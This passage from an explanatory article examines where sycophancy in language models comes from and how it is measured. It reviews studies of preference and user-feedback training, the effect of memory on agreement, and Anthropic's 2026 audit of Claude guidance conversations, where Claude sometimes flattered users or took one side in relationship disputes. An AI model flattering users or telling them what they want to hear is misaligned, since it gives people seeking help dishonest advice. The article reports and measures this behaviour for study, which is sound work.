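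These results weaken the claim that preference training is always the cause of sycophancy. They are weaker evidence about ChatGPT, because open models rarely learn from the live feedback of millions of users. Lambert notes in his textbook that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully public human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it, and that many teams use AI judgments instead. The example answers in supervised fine-tuning can also come from existing chatbots. If those chatbots had learned to flatter from human preferences, a new model could learn to flatter by imitating them, and human preferences would still be the original cause.

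Two smaller results from 2024 also showed little effect. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* reports a preliminary test on 100 poems, in which Starling-LM, a version of OpenChat-3.5 with further reinforcement learning, was only marginally more sycophantic than OpenChat-3.5 itself. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* describes models trained on user feedback, which is closer to OpenAI's situation. The models commented on poems, arguments and math solutions, and were sometimes told that the user really liked or disliked the work. Training barely changed their scores. Perhaps user feedback doesn't make models sycophantic across the board, or perhaps a standard test like this misses the harm it does, as OpenAI's evaluations did before the April launch.

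### Sycophancy in more recent models

OpenAI suspected that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested something similar on 14 models, using 3,298 messages written to elicit inappropriate agreement with particular fictional people. Placing a profile of the matching person directly before the message raised such agreement by 6.97 percentage points. An earlier conversation full of personal details also raised it, even if the details were about someone else, while a long impersonal text lowered it slightly. These increases occurred without further training, so choosing better raters might not prevent them.

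The largest recent measurement of sycophancy in real use is Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its model Claude from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from different users. In roughly 38,000 of these, people wanted advice on what to do in their own lives. An automated grader assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly.

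It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations. The rate was 38% for spirituality and 25% for relationships. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total but about a third of the sycophantic ones. In some, Claude agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side. People pushed back on Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Across all the guidance conversations, the sycophancy rate was 18% when people pushed back and 9% when they did not.

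Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial relationship scenarios for training. Claude produced two answers to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude, rather than a user, graded them against the company's written principles. Anthropic then tested its new models on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Each new model had to continue the conversation as if it had written the earlier replies. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved in other areas.

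Anthropic cautions that much else had changed between the two models, so it can't say how much the new training data contributed. The grader was a Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, and people checked only a small subset of its classifications, from conversations that users had agreed to share. The 9% figure therefore depends partly on what one Claude model classifies as sycophancy in another.
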